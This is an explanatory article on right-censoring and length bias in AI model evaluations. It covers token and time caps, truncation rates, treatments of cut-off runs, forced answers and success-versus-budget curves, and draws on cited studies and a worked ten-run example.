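# Right-censoring and length bias in evaluations of long reasoning and agent traces

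## What is recorded when a run is cut off

An observation is right-censored if it ends before the event of interest happens. If a medical study closes while a patient is still alive, the researchers know only that the patient's death will come after the closing date. Evaluations of AI models produce similar records when a run hits a limit on tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write), steps, time or money. The log then shows only that the model had not finished yet. Length bias is a related problem. A long run gives a behaviour more chances to appear, so a raw count of behaviours partly measures length. Both problems distort success rates, behaviour frequencies and comparisons between models. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with the time until an event, has tools for some of this, and its basic definitions apply to model runs with little change.

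### Traces and how they end

A trace is the full record of one attempt at a task. For a reasoning model, which works through a problem in writing before it answers, the trace is a single long text. The model produces this text one token at a time and ends it with a special end-of-sequence token (Nagpal, 2025, *Estimation of Language Model Generation Length*).

An agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running commands on a computer. *Proper Scoring Rules for Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (Raghu, Pandey and Pandey, 2026) represents an agent's trace as an alternating sequence of observations and actions. The run ends by itself when the agent submits its work, which can be by far the most common ending even on very long tasks. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) ran fourteen models on 26 engineering tasks with time limits of 4 to 18 hours, and 91% of the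 2,912 runs ended with the agent's final submission.

Other runs end because something outside the model stops them. The simplest limit is a maximum number of output tokens. Another is the context window, the fixed amount of text a model can handle at once. The prompt and answer share this window, so a long prompt leaves less room for the answer, and two runs of the same model can have different caps on answer length. Agent evaluations add limits on the whole run. Inspect, the evaluation software of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), has separate settings for clock time, working time, messages, turns, tokens and cost, according to UK AISI's *Setting Limits*. A turn is one call to the model and often results in several messages. Working time is clock time minus time spent waiting, such as for a busy model provider, so a run can last much longer than its working-time limit.

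To analyse runs that were cut off, the evaluator has to know why each one stopped. Model providers return some of this information. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback*, the documentation for its Claude models, lists separate codes for a response that ended naturally, one that reached the output limit and one that filled the context window. These codes are not enough for an agent, because each describes a single call, and a call that stops for tool use does not end the run.

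Length alone is a slightly unreliable substitute for the stop reason. In *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished*, Jiang, Fang and Yu (2026) analysed 278,700 responses to competition mathematics questions with a cap of 4,096 output tokens. They could not tell from their records whether a response of exactly 4,096 tokens had finished or been cut off, so they counted all 9,523 responses at the cap (3.4%) as unfinished. This introduces almost no error when the cap is thousands of tokens, but it could matter with a cap of twenty agent steps, since many runs might finish on step twenty.

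### Event time, censoring time and the recorded pair

One of those questions is to find the least odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1, which is 97. Jiang and colleagues show three responses from Qwen3-8B. In the first, the model answers 97 after 1,478 tokens. In the second, it makes an arithmetic error, rejects 97, and answers 353 after 3,032 tokens. In the third, it reaches the cap while still testing small primes, having got as far as 43.

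Choose an event whose timing is of interest; here, let it be the model finishing its response. The event time $T$ is the length at which the event happens, or would happen if nobody stopped the run. The censoring time $C$ is the length at which the limit stops the run. The log never holds both in full. It holds the smaller one and a flag for which of the two it was:

$$Z = \min(T, C), \qquad \Delta = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } T \le C \text{ (the event was seen)} \\ 0 & \text{if } T > C \text{ (the run is right-censored)} \end{cases}$$

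The response that answers 97 has $Z = 1478$ and $\Delta = 1$, so $T = 1478$. The response that reached the cap has $Z = 4096$ and $\Delta = 0$, so we know only that $T > 4096$. It might have reached 97 a few hundred tokens later, given a wrong number, or gone on for a very long time. Evaluation software usually has to score such a run anyway, and in Inspect the score is nearly always "incorrect".

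The flag depends on the choice of event. If the event is finishing, the response that answers 353 also has $\Delta = 1$. If the event is a correct answer, that response is neither a success nor a censored run, because it has ended and no correct answer can follow. Statisticians call such an ending a competing event. Jiang and colleagues therefore record 1 for a correct completion, 2 for an incorrect one and 0 for a run that the cap stopped.

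Censoring is administrative when the evaluator fixes the cap in advance, regardless of what happens in the run, and this is the benign case. Stopping a run because it seems to be failing makes the censoring informative, because the stopping time then carries information about the outcome.

The phrase "would happen if nobody stopped the run" rests on the assumption that $T$ does not depend on the cap, so that a larger cap would have shown more of the same trace. Jiang and colleagues assume this explicitly when they reuse their responses to study smaller budgets. The assumption seems safe when the model has no information about the cap, but it can fail badly when the agent can read the limit in its instructions. When Cole and colleagues told Claude Opus 5.5 that it had eight hours for an aircraft design task instead of four, its score rose by 14.3 points on their 100-point scale, although 38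 of the 48 eight-hour runs finished within four hours and no run reached its limit. The agent had paced its work to fit the deadline. In an evaluation like that, changing $C$ also changes $T$, so an event time can be interpreted only together with the limit that the agent was told.

### The survival function and the hazard

Two functions describe how event times are spread out. Count length in whole steps 1, 2, 3 and so on, where a step may be an agent action, a token or a block of a thousand tokens. The survival function is the probability that the event has not happened by step $t$:

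$$S(t) = P(T > t).$$

The survival function starts at $S(0) = 1$ and never increases. The word "survival" comes from medicine and has no good or bad sense here. If the event is a correct answer, a low survival function is desirable.

The hazard is the probability that the event happens at step $t$, given that it has not happened before:

$$h(t) = P(T = t \mid T \ge t).$$

With discrete steps like these, the hazard is a conditional probability, so it lies between zero and one, as in *Survival prediction models*, an introduction to discrete-time methods. In continuous time the hazard is a rate, which can exceed one. A hazard needs a unit, because 0.2 per thousand tokens is very different from 0.2 per token.

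Each function gives the other. A run has no event by step $t$ if it had none by step $t-1$ and then got through step $t$ without one. So $S(t) = S(t-1)\,(1 - h(t))$, and repeating this back to the start gives

$$S(t) = (1-h(1))\,(1-h(2)) \cdots (1-h(t)).$$

To go the other way, take the share of survival lost at step $t$:

$$h(t) = \frac{S(t-1) - S(t)}{S(t-1)}.$$

Suppose the hazards at the first three steps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. Survival is then 0.9 after the first step, 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 after the second, and 0.72 × 0.5 = 0.36 after the third. We can recover the hazard at step three from the survival values as (0.72 − 0.36) / 0.72 = 0.5. The chance that the event falls exactly on step three is 0.36, which differs from the hazard because the hazard is calculated only among runs that reached that step.

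That last property makes the hazard useful for capped runs. Only runs still going and still under observation just before step $t$ matter for the hazard at $t$. The standard name for this group is the risk set (Lillelund, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Stop Chasing the C-index when Evaluating Survival Analysis Models*). A run that the cap stops at step 50 belongs to the risk set for each of its first 50 steps and then leaves it. We can use those 50 steps without guessing how the run would have ended, provided that the runs that leave this way are representative of the runs that stay.

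### Two meanings of "truncated"

In machine learning, a truncated generation is one that a limit cut short. Anthropic's documentation and Nagpal both use the word this way, and Nagpal points out that statisticians call these cases right-censored.

Statisticians use "truncated" for a sample that leaves out all cases outside some range, so the analyst does not know how many are missing. Truncation loses more information than censoring, which keeps a row in the data for every case, with a bound on the unknown value.

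Censored data can easily become truncated data. Suppose a team runs a thousand problems, deletes every response that hit the cap because it has no final answer to grade, and passes on the rest without a count of the deletions. The deleted responses were truncated in the machine-learning sense, and would have been censored records if the team had kept them. The remaining sample is truncated in the statistical sense, because it contains only runs short enough to fit under the cap. Later analysis cannot recover the missing rows without strong assumptions about their unobserved lengths. Because "truncated" has both meanings, "cut off" or "censored" is a safer term for a run that a limit stopped.

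### The choice of clock

So far "length" could mean tokens, steps, minutes or dollars. These clocks do not agree, and changing the clock can change which model looks best. Cole and colleagues ran six models at time limits from 1/128 of the full allowance up to the whole of it:

- By hours, GPT-6 Astra leads Claude Fable 5.2 by 5 to 7 points at every limit up to an eighth of the full one. Fable draws level at a quarter and leads by 10 points at the full limit.
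- By tokens, Astra scores highest at every token count that its runs reach. Fable gets ahead only by using more tokens than Astra ever does.
- By money, GPT-6.1 Sol scores highest from about 0.33 dollars to about 50 dollars a run.

At the full limit, Fable used 211 million tokens and cost $105 per run, while Astra used 89 million tokens and cost $235. An evaluator will therefore cut off Fable first by capping tokens, but Astra first by capping spending.

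Token counts differ in what they include. Jiang and colleagues count only output, while Cole and colleagues count input plus output. Inspect counts both by default, but an evaluator can choose output only or a weighted sum, such as a tenth of the input plus all of the output. For single answers the difference may be small. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) ranks models by how efficiently they reason, and on three benchmarks the ranking hardly changed when total tokens replaced output tokens (rank correlations of 0.987 to 1, where 1 means the same order). I don't expect that to hold for agents, because their input grows with the conversation. In the same paper, replacing tokens with elapsed seconds reordered the models, with a correlation of 0.90 on one benchmark and only 0.27 on another. *SaltBench* (2026) notes that token counts are also hard to compare across vendors, because each vendor counts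 its own categories of token.

Token count and waiting time also diverge when work runs in parallel. Sixteen independent attempts at a problem can run at the same time, while a method that has the model revise its answer in rounds must wait for each round to finish. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compares the two approaches at equal numbers of generated tokens and notes that the revising methods would look worse if measured by waiting time.

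An eight-hour limit gives every run the same censoring time $C$ in hours. In tokens, each run has its own $C$, which is higher if the agent spent those hours writing and lower if it spent them waiting for a long computation. Censoring that is administrative in one unit may therefore be informative in another, since how an agent uses its time is probably related to how well it is doing. It is cleaner to analyse runs in the unit that the limit used, or at least to check whether the result changes after conversion.

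Results can depend on where a clock starts as well as on what it counts. Vilsmeier, Büchele and colleagues (2026), in *The choice of time scales in survival analysis has implications*, studied 29,607 older patients with fractures in German hospitals, and asked whether a hospital's certification as a specialised centre changed the risk of death. With time counted from admission, the hazard of death after certification was 1.04 times the hazard before it, which is compatible with no effect. With time counted by calendar date, the ratio was 1.13, which appeared to show a clear harm. This was an artefact, because the risk of death is highest just after admission and then falls, and on any date when the two groups overlapped, the patients from before certification had been in hospital longer. When the researchers matched patients by admission date, the ratio was 0.99.

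Measuring time in a trace by position in the context window causes the same problem. A run with a 6,000-token prompt starts at position 6,000, so at any given position it has generated fewer tokens than a run with a shorter prompt. Counting from the first generated token avoids this.

### Ten invented runs

The ten runs below are an invented example, small enough to work through by hand. Lengths are in thousands of generated tokens. The prompt and answer share one context window, and the prompts differ in length, so the cap on generated tokens differs between runs. The code follows the scheme of Jiang and colleagues.

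| Run | Recorded length $Z$ | How the run ended | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | correct answer | 1 |
| B | 2 | wrong answer | 2 |
| C | 3 | cut off | 0 |
| D | 4 | correct answer | 1 |
| E | 5 | cut off | 0 |
| F | 6 | wrong answer | 2 |
| G | 7 | correct answer | 1 |
| H | 8 | cut off | 0 |
| I | 9 | correct answer | 1 |
| J | 10 | cut off | 0 |

Four runs gave a correct answer, two gave a wrong one, and the limit stopped the other four. For the six runs that finished, the recorded length is the event time of finishing, and the cap was higher. For the four that were stopped (C, E, H and J), the recorded length is the cap. Run C had a long prompt that left little room, so it stopped at 3 thousand tokens, and its row doesn't show whether it was close to an answer.

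## How token caps change accuracy scores

A benchmark still has to score run C, and usually gives it a zero, the same as a wrong answer. Reasoning models often put their reasoning between two tags and the answer after the closing tag, and one cap normally covers both. If the reasoning uses up the cap, the run ends before the model writes an answer, and the grading software receives only unfinished reasoning. Its parser looks for the answer in an agreed place, such as inside a LaTeX box, and finds nothing.

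Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, notes that such caps originally suited tasks with very short outputs, such as a single letter. In one run, Verma tested Qwen3-8B with thinking mode on and a cap of 256 total tokens. The model used all 256 tokens on reasoning in every response and never wrote an answer. It still scored 8.4%, presumably because the parser picked up some correct numbers from the unfinished reasoning.

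### What each treatment estimates

Let $b$ be the token cap, $T$ the length at which the run would finish without the cap, and $Y = 1$ if its final answer is correct. Evaluators can count a run stopped by the cap as a failure, drop it, or make the model answer immediately, and each choice estimates a different quantity.

Counting a capped run as a failure estimates $P(T \le b \text{ and } Y = 1)$, the probability of a correct answer within the cap. The estimate is unbiased because each log records whether a correct answer arrived in time. It is the right number for a user who will run the model under the same cap. On the ten invented runs, it gives 4/10, or 40%. Those runs had different caps, so the 40% applies only to that mix of caps. It doesn't estimate success within 10 thousand tokens, because run C's cap was lower than that.

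Dropping capped runs estimates accuracy among the runs that finish:

$$P(Y = 1 \mid T \le b) = \frac{P(T \le b \text{ and } Y = 1)}{P(T \le b)}.$$

Of the ten runs, six finished under the cap and four of those were correct, which gives an accuracy of 4/6, or 67%. This figure indicates how far to trust an answer the model delivered. It matches the model's accuracy without a cap only if the capped runs would have succeeded as often as the others, though people often read it that way regardless. The four capped runs might all have ended correctly or all wrongly, so the uncapped success rate for these ten runs could be anything from 40% to 80%. Hard problems tend to take longer, so 67% is probably too high.

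Dropping unfinished responses can make a model look perfect when the cap is tight. In *The Coupling Tax*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen3-8B in thinking mode on GSM8K, a benchmark whose test set has 1,319 grade-school mathematics problems. With a cap of 256 tokens, only 1.4% of responses finished, and all of those were correct. Accuracy would be 100% if the unfinished responses were dropped, but it was 18.0% over all responses.

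The third treatment ends the reasoning at the cap and prompts the model for an answer. It estimates the accuracy of a different procedure, "reason for at most $b$ tokens, then answer", and uses some tokens beyond the cap.

| Treatment of a capped run | What the score estimates | Ten invented runs |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | Success within the cap | 4/10 = 40% |
| Drop | Success among runs that finish within the cap | 4/6 = 67% |
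| Force an answer | Success of reasoning up to the cap and then answering | Needs four new answers |

Many published scores mix these treatments, because the parser tries to recover an answer from the unfinished text. Nie and colleagues fall back on the last number in the output. They then split accuracy by whether the response finished:

$$\text{Acc}(b) = F(b)\,\alpha_c + (1 - F(b))\,\alpha_t,$$

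where $F(b)$ is the share that finishes within the cap, $\alpha_c$ is accuracy among those responses, and $\alpha_t$ is accuracy among the ones that the cap stopped. With a cap of 512 tokens, 37.4% finished and 99.0% of them were correct, while the last-number rule found a correct answer in 31.8% of the others. The total is 0.374 × 99.0% + 0.626 × 31.8% = 56.9%. If every capped response counted as a failure, $\alpha_t$ would be zero and the score would be about 37%.

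Nie and colleagues also report that accuracy drops below 6% without any recovery rules, and they attribute this to the capped responses. Capped responses can't fully explain the drop, because 37.4% of responses finished and nearly all of those were correct. Only 6.1% of all responses contained a marked final answer, so the parser must also have needed the last-number rule for most of the finished responses.

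### The truncation rate

The truncation rate is the share of responses that stop because they reach the cap. Verma recommends it as the first thing to check when a score looks too low. To show why, Verma ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K and changed nothing except the cap:

| Cap (tokens) | Truncation rate | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 100.0% | 2.27% |
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.85% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.55% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.04% |
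| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.18% |

If the model has no information about the cap, raising the cap can increase the score by at most the truncation rate, because only the responses that were cut off can change. At 512 tokens, the score could rise by at most 3.0 points, and doubling the cap raised it by 1.14. The score of 51.55% at 256 tokens was very weak evidence of what the model could do, because the cap had stopped 59.2% of responses and a larger one might have raised the score to anything up to 100%.

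A response that reaches the cap can still be scored as correct. In the 256-token row, only 40.8% of responses finished but 51.55% were scored as correct, so at least 10.75% of all responses must have reached the cap with the right number already in the text.

The truncation rate depends on the whole set-up, so it can't be carried over from another evaluation of the same model. Nie and colleagues also gave Qwen3-8B a cap of 256 tokens on GSM8K, with thinking mode off, and 88.8% of responses finished. Accuracy was 87.5%, 36 points above Verma's figure at the same cap. Differences in prompts and parsing rules could both contribute to that gap. When the truncation rate is low and the score is still poor, the parser is a likely cause. Verma applied three parsing rules to the same responses, generated with a cap of 512 tokens, and got accuracies from 54.59% to 90.37%.

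An average truncation rate can hide a much higher rate in part of the data. In *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-5, at medium reasoning effort, to add binary numbers of 8 to 128 digits. They used four input formats and 128 problems at each size, and scored responses cut off by the token cap as wrong. Truncation rates ranged from 3% to 25% across formats. The cap stopped responses most often at intermediate sizes, and in three of the four formats accuracy did not fall steadily as the numbers got longer. From the accuracy scores alone, a reader might conclude that GPT-5 has particular difficulty with medium-length addition.

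Leaving out the capped responses would raise accuracy at intermediate sizes by up to 0.58, on a scale from 0 to 1. At the size with the largest rise, at least 58% of responses must have reached the cap, although no format had an overall rate above 25%. To see why, suppose a share $c$ of responses reached the cap and accuracy over all responses was $p$. Dropping the capped responses raises accuracy by $pc/(1-c)$, to $p/(1-c)$. Since $p$ cannot exceed $1-c$, the rise cannot exceed $c$. The study's main conclusion still holds, because the study grades each task as easy or hard by accuracy at 128 digits, and dropping the capped responses changes none of those grades.

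A high truncation rate lowers scores because responses are unfinished, not because they are short. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) capped Qwen3-4B at 2,048 tokens on four reasoning benchmarks. The cap stopped 93.3% of runs, and average accuracy fell from 62.4% to 31.9%. Two versions of the model trained to use shorter reasoning scored 61.0% and 62.3% with outputs about as long as the capped ones.

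The most direct remedy is to raise the cap and rerun, if the budget allows. *GVS5H* (2026), a study of coding models, raised the cap for Qwen3.8-27B from 128,000 to 250,000 tokens, which increased its score by 3.2 points to 70.0%. Scoring only the runs that produced code gave 71.8%. *GVS5H* uses such scores to bound the effect of the cap, but the bound holds only if the runs without code would have done no better than the rest. This method also excludes runs that produced no code for other reasons, such as a refusal.

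Verma advises evaluators to choose the cap on a separate set of problems, raising it until the truncation rate is near zero and the score has levelled off. The published result should report the cap, the distribution of lengths, the truncation rate and the conditions that ended generation. Breaking scores down by difficulty or problem size would also have exposed the flaw in the addition test.

### Overflow, loops and early endings

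Some runs reach even a very generous cap. Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026), in *Reasoning-Trace Overflow in Code Generation*, gave seven open models 32,000 output tokens per problem on six coding benchmarks. They define overflow as reaching the cap while still inside the reasoning, with no answer tokens at all. (If the cap stops a run halfway through its answer, that run is right-censored too, but it falls outside this definition.)

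Overflow was rare on simple functions and common on competition problems, where several models overflowed on more than half of the tasks. Several models also overflowed often on short functions when they only had to work out an input, even though the answer to that task is very short. Within the Qwen3 family, overflow fell sharply as models grew from 8 to 32 billion parameters.

Twist and colleagues found loops in 94% of the overflowed runs. They counted a loop when a trace ended in three or more repeats of the same passage, totaling at least 2,000 characters. Among runs that used more than 16,000 reasoning tokens and still produced an answer, 99% had no detected loop. Length alone is therefore a poor sign that a run is stuck, and halving the cap would have stopped many runs that were still making progress.

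For a looping run, the event time $T$ may be infinite. This can't be proved from the log, so the run is still formally right-censored, but a larger cap would probably only produce more repetition. Scoring such a run as a failure then gives nearly the same result at any cap, and dropping it would remove a real failure from the data. The proportion of overflowed runs that loop varies by model. Twist and colleagues detected loops in only 62% of the overflowed runs of OLMo3-7B, so a larger cap might help that model more than the others.

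Their experiments always chose the most probable next token, which may encourage repetition. However, Chen (2026) also found mostly loops when using random sampling in *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*. Chen generated 45,000 responses from three models to MATH-500, a set of 500 competition math problems, with a cap of 65,536 tokens. Only 31 responses reached the cap, and 25 of those ended in exact repetition. For each model, 99% of responses were shorter than 23,000 tokens, so halving the cap would still have cut off fewer than 1% of responses. With so few capped responses, counting them as failures or dropping them gives almost the same accuracy.

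Capped responses can use a lot of compute even when they are rare. For the largest model, Llama-3.3-70B, six capped responses out of 15,000 accounted for 60.2% of the sum of squared output lengths, which Chen uses as a rough measure of compute. Evaluators therefore have a practical reason to keep a cap even when it hardly affects accuracy.

A trace can also lack an answer because the model ended it well below the cap, for example in the middle of its reasoning. A larger cap would not change the result, so the run is not censored and counts as a wrong answer (code 2 in the ten-run table).

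Some classifications put traces that reached the token cap in the same class as traces that ended before the reasoning was closed. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang, 2026) studies models that lose their written reasoning after further training on data that contains none. It sorts traces into valid, empty, missing and truncated, and reports accuracy among valid traces beside overall accuracy to distinguish a model that reasons badly from one that has stopped reasoning. Its "truncated" class includes both kinds of trace, so an analyst would need the stop reason or the token count to tell which runs are censored.

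### Answers forced from partial reasoning

Forcing the model to answer at the cap gives every run an answer, which seems to avoid censoring, but the quality of those answers is disputed. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) let DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B finish its reasoning on MATH-500, then cut each trace short and added a sentence telling the model to answer. The model still solved over 90% of the problems it had originally solved when given the first three quarters of its reasoning, about 75% when given the first half, and nearly 50% when given the first quarter. Some of its originally wrong answers also became right.

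*Broken Chains* (Su, Purushothaman and colleagues, 2026) concludes that incomplete reasoning actively misleads some models. The study limited four models to between 10% and 70% of the tokens they normally used on mathematics problems. At half its normal length, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with reasoning and 53% when told to answer directly. Grok 4.1 kept 80% to 90% accuracy at 30% of its normal length.

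That conclusion is stronger than their design supports. They describe a token limit but no step that makes the model answer on reaching it. A limit at half the usual length would stop many runs before they answered, and those runs would score zero whether or not the partial reasoning was misleading. Nie and colleagues made a more direct comparison on 106 MATH-500 problems where the reasoning always hit a cap of 1,024 tokens. Accuracy was 10.4% when the unfinished output was scored as it stood and 35.8% when the same model wrote an answer from the partial reasoning in a separate pass, so the partial reasoning had some value that the capped score did not reflect.

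The 35.8% is still far below what Han and colleagues found, probably in large part because the traces were chosen differently. Han and colleagues truncated traces whose full length they knew, and their retention figures cover only problems the model had solved. On the 106 problems, the model had finished neither a short direct answer nor its longer reasoning. Capped runs in a real evaluation resemble the runs on these 106 problems. Their full length is unknown, so a retention rate measured at "half the reasoning" can't be applied to them.

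In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) interrupted models at fixed fractions of their reasoning on mathematics and programming tasks and made them answer. Accuracy mostly rose with the amount of reasoning allowed. But after an early interruption, models often kept reasoning inside the answer, which could make it ten times longer. A model forced to answer after 4,000 tokens of reasoning may therefore use many more than 4,000 in total, unless the evaluator also caps the answer.

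In the overflow study, Twist and colleagues ended the reasoning at budgets from 0 to 28,000 tokens and left the rest of the 32,000 tokens for the answer. With the best budget, CodeReason-7B scored almost 20 points above its normal score. OpenReason-7B did best on average with no reasoning. The researchers picked the best budget after seeing the results, so these gains are somewhat optimistic. Even so, this choice of scoring rule can greatly raise or lower the score of a model that often overflows.

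Forced answers also let evaluators plot accuracy against length. In *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments*, Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) asked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for an answer every 512 tokens on a separate branch, while the original trace continued undisturbed. Among traces still running, accuracy fell after about 2,000 tokens. This drop can be mistaken for evidence that longer reasoning makes answers worse.

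The group of traces was changing, however. Suppose four traces are running and three of them currently hold the right answer. If two of the correct ones finish, accuracy among the remaining two is 50%, down from 75%, although no answer has changed. Let $A(b)$ be 1 if the forced answer at length $b$ is correct, and let $M(b)$ be its average among traces still running at $b$. For a later length $b'$, Zhou and colleagues split the change into two parts:

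$$M(b') - M(b) = \underbrace{E[A(b') - A(b) \mid T \ge b']}_{\text{answers changing}} + \underbrace{E[A(b) \mid T \ge b'] - E[A(b) \mid T \ge b]}_{\text{traces leaving}}.$$

Accuracy among traces still running fell by 8.3 points between 2,048 and 4,096 tokens. Changed answers raised it by 8.5 points, and the departure of finished traces lowered it by 16.8. The two effects had the same signs in all eleven tested combinations of model, benchmark and settings. The evidence is weaker at greater lengths. Between 4,096 and 16,384 tokens, the estimated gain from changed answers was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from −4.4 to 21.8.

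Continuing to reason can make a model lose a correct answer. Zhou and colleagues took 379 points where the 1.5B model already had the right answer and sampled four new continuations from each. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points on average, with most of the loss on a few problems. *VERS* (2026) compared stopping with continuing on questions where the model's answer had settled, whether or not it was right. Accuracy was 49.4% when the model stopped reasoning and answered, and 53.2% when it continued. The two results are compatible because a model that starts from a correct answer can only keep it or lose it, while a sample that includes wrong answers also gives the model a chance to correct them. In *VERS*, stopping lowered accuracy by 7.1 percentage points on the questions where the settled answer was wrong.

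## Agent success as a function of the budget

When a cap stops many runs, the score at that cap gives little idea of the score at a larger one. Some evaluators of agents therefore report success over a range of budgets. If every run gets a large budget and the log records when it first succeeded, they can calculate the score at any smaller budget without running the agent again.

### The cumulative success curve

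Let $\kappa_i$ be the number of tokens that run $i$ had used when it first succeeded, with $\kappa_i = \infty$ if it never did. The cumulative success curve gives the share of the $N$ runs that had succeeded by each level of spending $b$:

$$Q(b) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}(\kappa_i \le b).$$

In the ten invented runs, the correct answers came at 1, 4, 7 and 9 thousand tokens, so the curve steps up to 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% at those points. Above 3 thousand tokens, the curve is only a lower bound, because the formula counts run C as a failure even though its cap had already stopped it. If all runs have the same cap, this problem disappears and $Q(b) = 1 - S(b)$ up to that cap, where the event is a correct answer and a run that ends wrongly never has the event. A benchmark score that counts capped runs as failures is one point on this curve.

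In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) plotted success against dollars spent per attempt on Cybench, a set of 39 hacking challenges. They ran most models with a cap of $2.10 per attempt, then rescored the finished traces, counting any run that had spent more than $0.80 as failed. Claude Opus 4.8 dropped from 74.4% to 55.6%, DeepSeek v4 Flash from 86.3% to 76.1%, and GPT-5.5 only from 94.0% to 91.5%. The lower cap therefore widened DeepSeek's lead over Opus from 11.9 to 20.5 points.

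The curve of agent success against budget stops at the real cap on the runs. DeepSeek v4 Pro scored 43.9% both originally and in the replay. Its runs had a real cap of $0.75, so they provide no information about spending above $0.80.

Readers often can't place a published score on a curve of success against budget because the source doesn't report the budget. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) checked 61 sources of benchmark results and found that 69% gave no token budget and 93% gave no limit on turns.

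A cumulative curve can never fall, since a success counts from the moment it happens. When an agent may answer more than once, the curve therefore overstates how well a user would do if they couldn't tell which answer was right. McFadyen and colleagues allowed up to 999 submissions per run and gave credit if any of them was right. When they scored only the first or last submission in runs without feedback, success dropped on most of their benchmarks, with the largest drop on medical questions, where models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

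### Gains beyond typical budgets

McFadyen and colleagues tested six models on five benchmarks. The models were three successive releases from Anthropic (Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6) and three from OpenAI (GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4). Each model ran each task ten times. In five of the runs it learned after every submission whether the answer was correct, and in the other five it got only an acknowledgement. When a conversation grew past 130,000 tokens, the software replaced the earlier turns with a summary so that the run could continue.

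They also reused UK AISI's results on two cybersecurity tests, again with five runs per task. The first is a set of 71 capture-the-flag tasks, in which the agent exploits a flaw to find a hidden string. Ten models attempted these with a cap of 50 million tokens. The second, The Last Ones, is a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which five models attempted with a cap of 100 million tokens.

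McFadyen and colleagues compared scores on the five main benchmarks at a typical published budget with scores at their own cap. The last column below gives the average gain in score per tenfold increase in budget.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Cap in the study | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1M | 10M | 11.7 | 11.7 |
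| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5M | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 86 | 0.9M to 7.3M | 10M | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 0.5M to 16M | 30M | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 100 | 16,000 | 10M | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The gains on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam are uncertain. They varied widely between models, and the 11.7-point gain on FrontierMath is only about one and a half of its twelve tasks. On Humanity's Last Exam, part of the gain comes from extra attempts at the answer. That gain was 15.5 points when the model learned whether each answer was correct and 8.3 points when it did not.

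TerminalBench gained about one point, but over a small increase in budget. Where typical budgets cover a range, McFadyen and colleagues measured the gain from the top of that range. For TerminalBench, this leaves only the increase from 7.3 to 10 million tokens, about a seventh of a tenfold increase on a logarithmic scale. The curve rose almost as steeply there as on FrontierMath.

This also explains a figure that seems to contradict the table. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post on the institute's work with large budgets, reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks and names TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro. It measures from 1 million to 10 million tokens, so it includes a much longer stretch of both curves. (It doesn't say whether 25% means percentage points or a relative increase.)

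It is not obvious whether 1 million or 7.3 million tokens is the fairer starting point. TerminalBench publishes time limits, not token limits, so McFadyen and colleagues converted them by checking how many tokens their own runs had used when the time ran out. The 7.3 million figure corresponds to the longest limit, 3.3 hours. The median limit is 15 minutes, so 1 million tokens is probably closer to normal practice for most tasks.

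To test for a plateau, McFadyen and colleagues measured how much the curve rose over the last doubling of the budget and expressed this as a rate per tenfold increase:

$$g = \frac{Q(\text{cap}) - Q(\text{cap}/2)}{\log_{10} 2}.$$

They call the remaining growth weak if $g$ is below one percentage point. Since $\log_{10} 2$ is about 0.3, this means a rise of less than 0.3 points over the second half of the budget. By this test, all six models were still improving on TerminalBench at 10 million tokens, all ten on the capture-the-flag tasks at 50 million, and three of five on The Last Ones at 100 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the typical 16,000 tokens. Results were mixed on FrontierMath, Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro.

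The test is very sensitive to individual runs. With 100 tasks and five runs each, two late successes out of 500 are enough to put a model above the threshold, and with FrontierMath's twelve tasks, one is enough. A curve can also level off because the runs have ended, even if more work would have helped. Without feedback, a guard against repeated answers ended at least 92% of runs on every benchmark except TerminalBench, so few of those runs reached the token cap.

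### One long run or several shorter ones

A budget of ten million tokens can go to one long run or be split among ten shorter ones. McFadyen and colleagues compared the two at equal total token use and counted a task as solved if any run solved it. At the full budget, ten runs raised success from 41.7% to 60.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, but only from 62.5% to 65.3% on FrontierMath. On the benchmarks where agents use tools, splitting the budget helped only near the cap, because each run needs many tokens to make progress. Splitting also requires a way to recognise the right answer among the ten runs.

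*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang et al., 2026) calculates how much repeated attempts should help on open-ended tasks, where every submission gets a numerical score. Suppose one agent makes $n$ independent attempts and another makes $m$, with all scores drawn from the same distribution. The best of the $n + m$ attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the first agent wins with odds of $n$ to $m$. On the Elo scale, a rating difference is $400 \log_{10}$ of the odds, so making ten times as many attempts gives an agent a 400-point advantage, whatever the task.

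They then measured four agent systems on fourteen problems, with up to 100 million tokens per session. Every system kept improving, and several at first gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in tokens. By the largest budgets, all four were gaining less than that, and starting again would have been a better use of the tokens. On one packing problem, three parallel sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 points, equivalent to winning about 82% of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points.

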